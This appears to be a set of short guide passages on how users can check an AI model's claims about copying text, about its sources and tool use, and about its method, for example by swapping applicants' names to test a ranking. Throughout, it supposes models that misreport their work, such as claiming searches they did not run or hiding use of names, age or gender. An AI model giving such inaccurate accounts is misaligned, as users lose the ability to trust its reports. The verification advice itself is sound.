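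To check a model's claim about copying, a user can ask it which sentences are most likely to come from existing texts and what the sources are. The answer is useful only as a list of leads. The user can then search for distinctive phrases of eight to ten words and run the whole text through a plagiarism checker, looking at the longest match as well as the percentage. Because a model may have changed the names in a copied passage, it helps to search again without them. Code and factual explanations need particular care. Someone choosing a provider can ask whether it blocks long matches, how long a match must be to be blocked, which collection the text is compared against, and whether altered copies are caught.

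Users can check a model's claim about its sources by asking for the exact passage behind each statement, finding it in the source, and checking that the model kept the source's qualifiers. If the model claims to have run a search or a calculation, they can read the tool's own log. When it matters that the model used only the document they supplied, they can change a fact in it slightly and see whether the answer changes in a new conversation.

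To test a model's claim about its method, a user can ask it to write out its working before it answers, and check whether that working is correct. The user can then change the input in ways that shouldn't matter if the claim is true. For instance, if a model claims to have ranked job applicants only by experience, the user can swap their names and schools and compare several rankings with and without the swap, because the results vary by chance. If the swap consistently changes the order, the claim is false. If the order stays the same, that is evidence only about names and schools, and the model may still be using age or gender. Where the rules require a particular method, the model can write a program that applies it, and the user can check the program and run it to produce the ranking.
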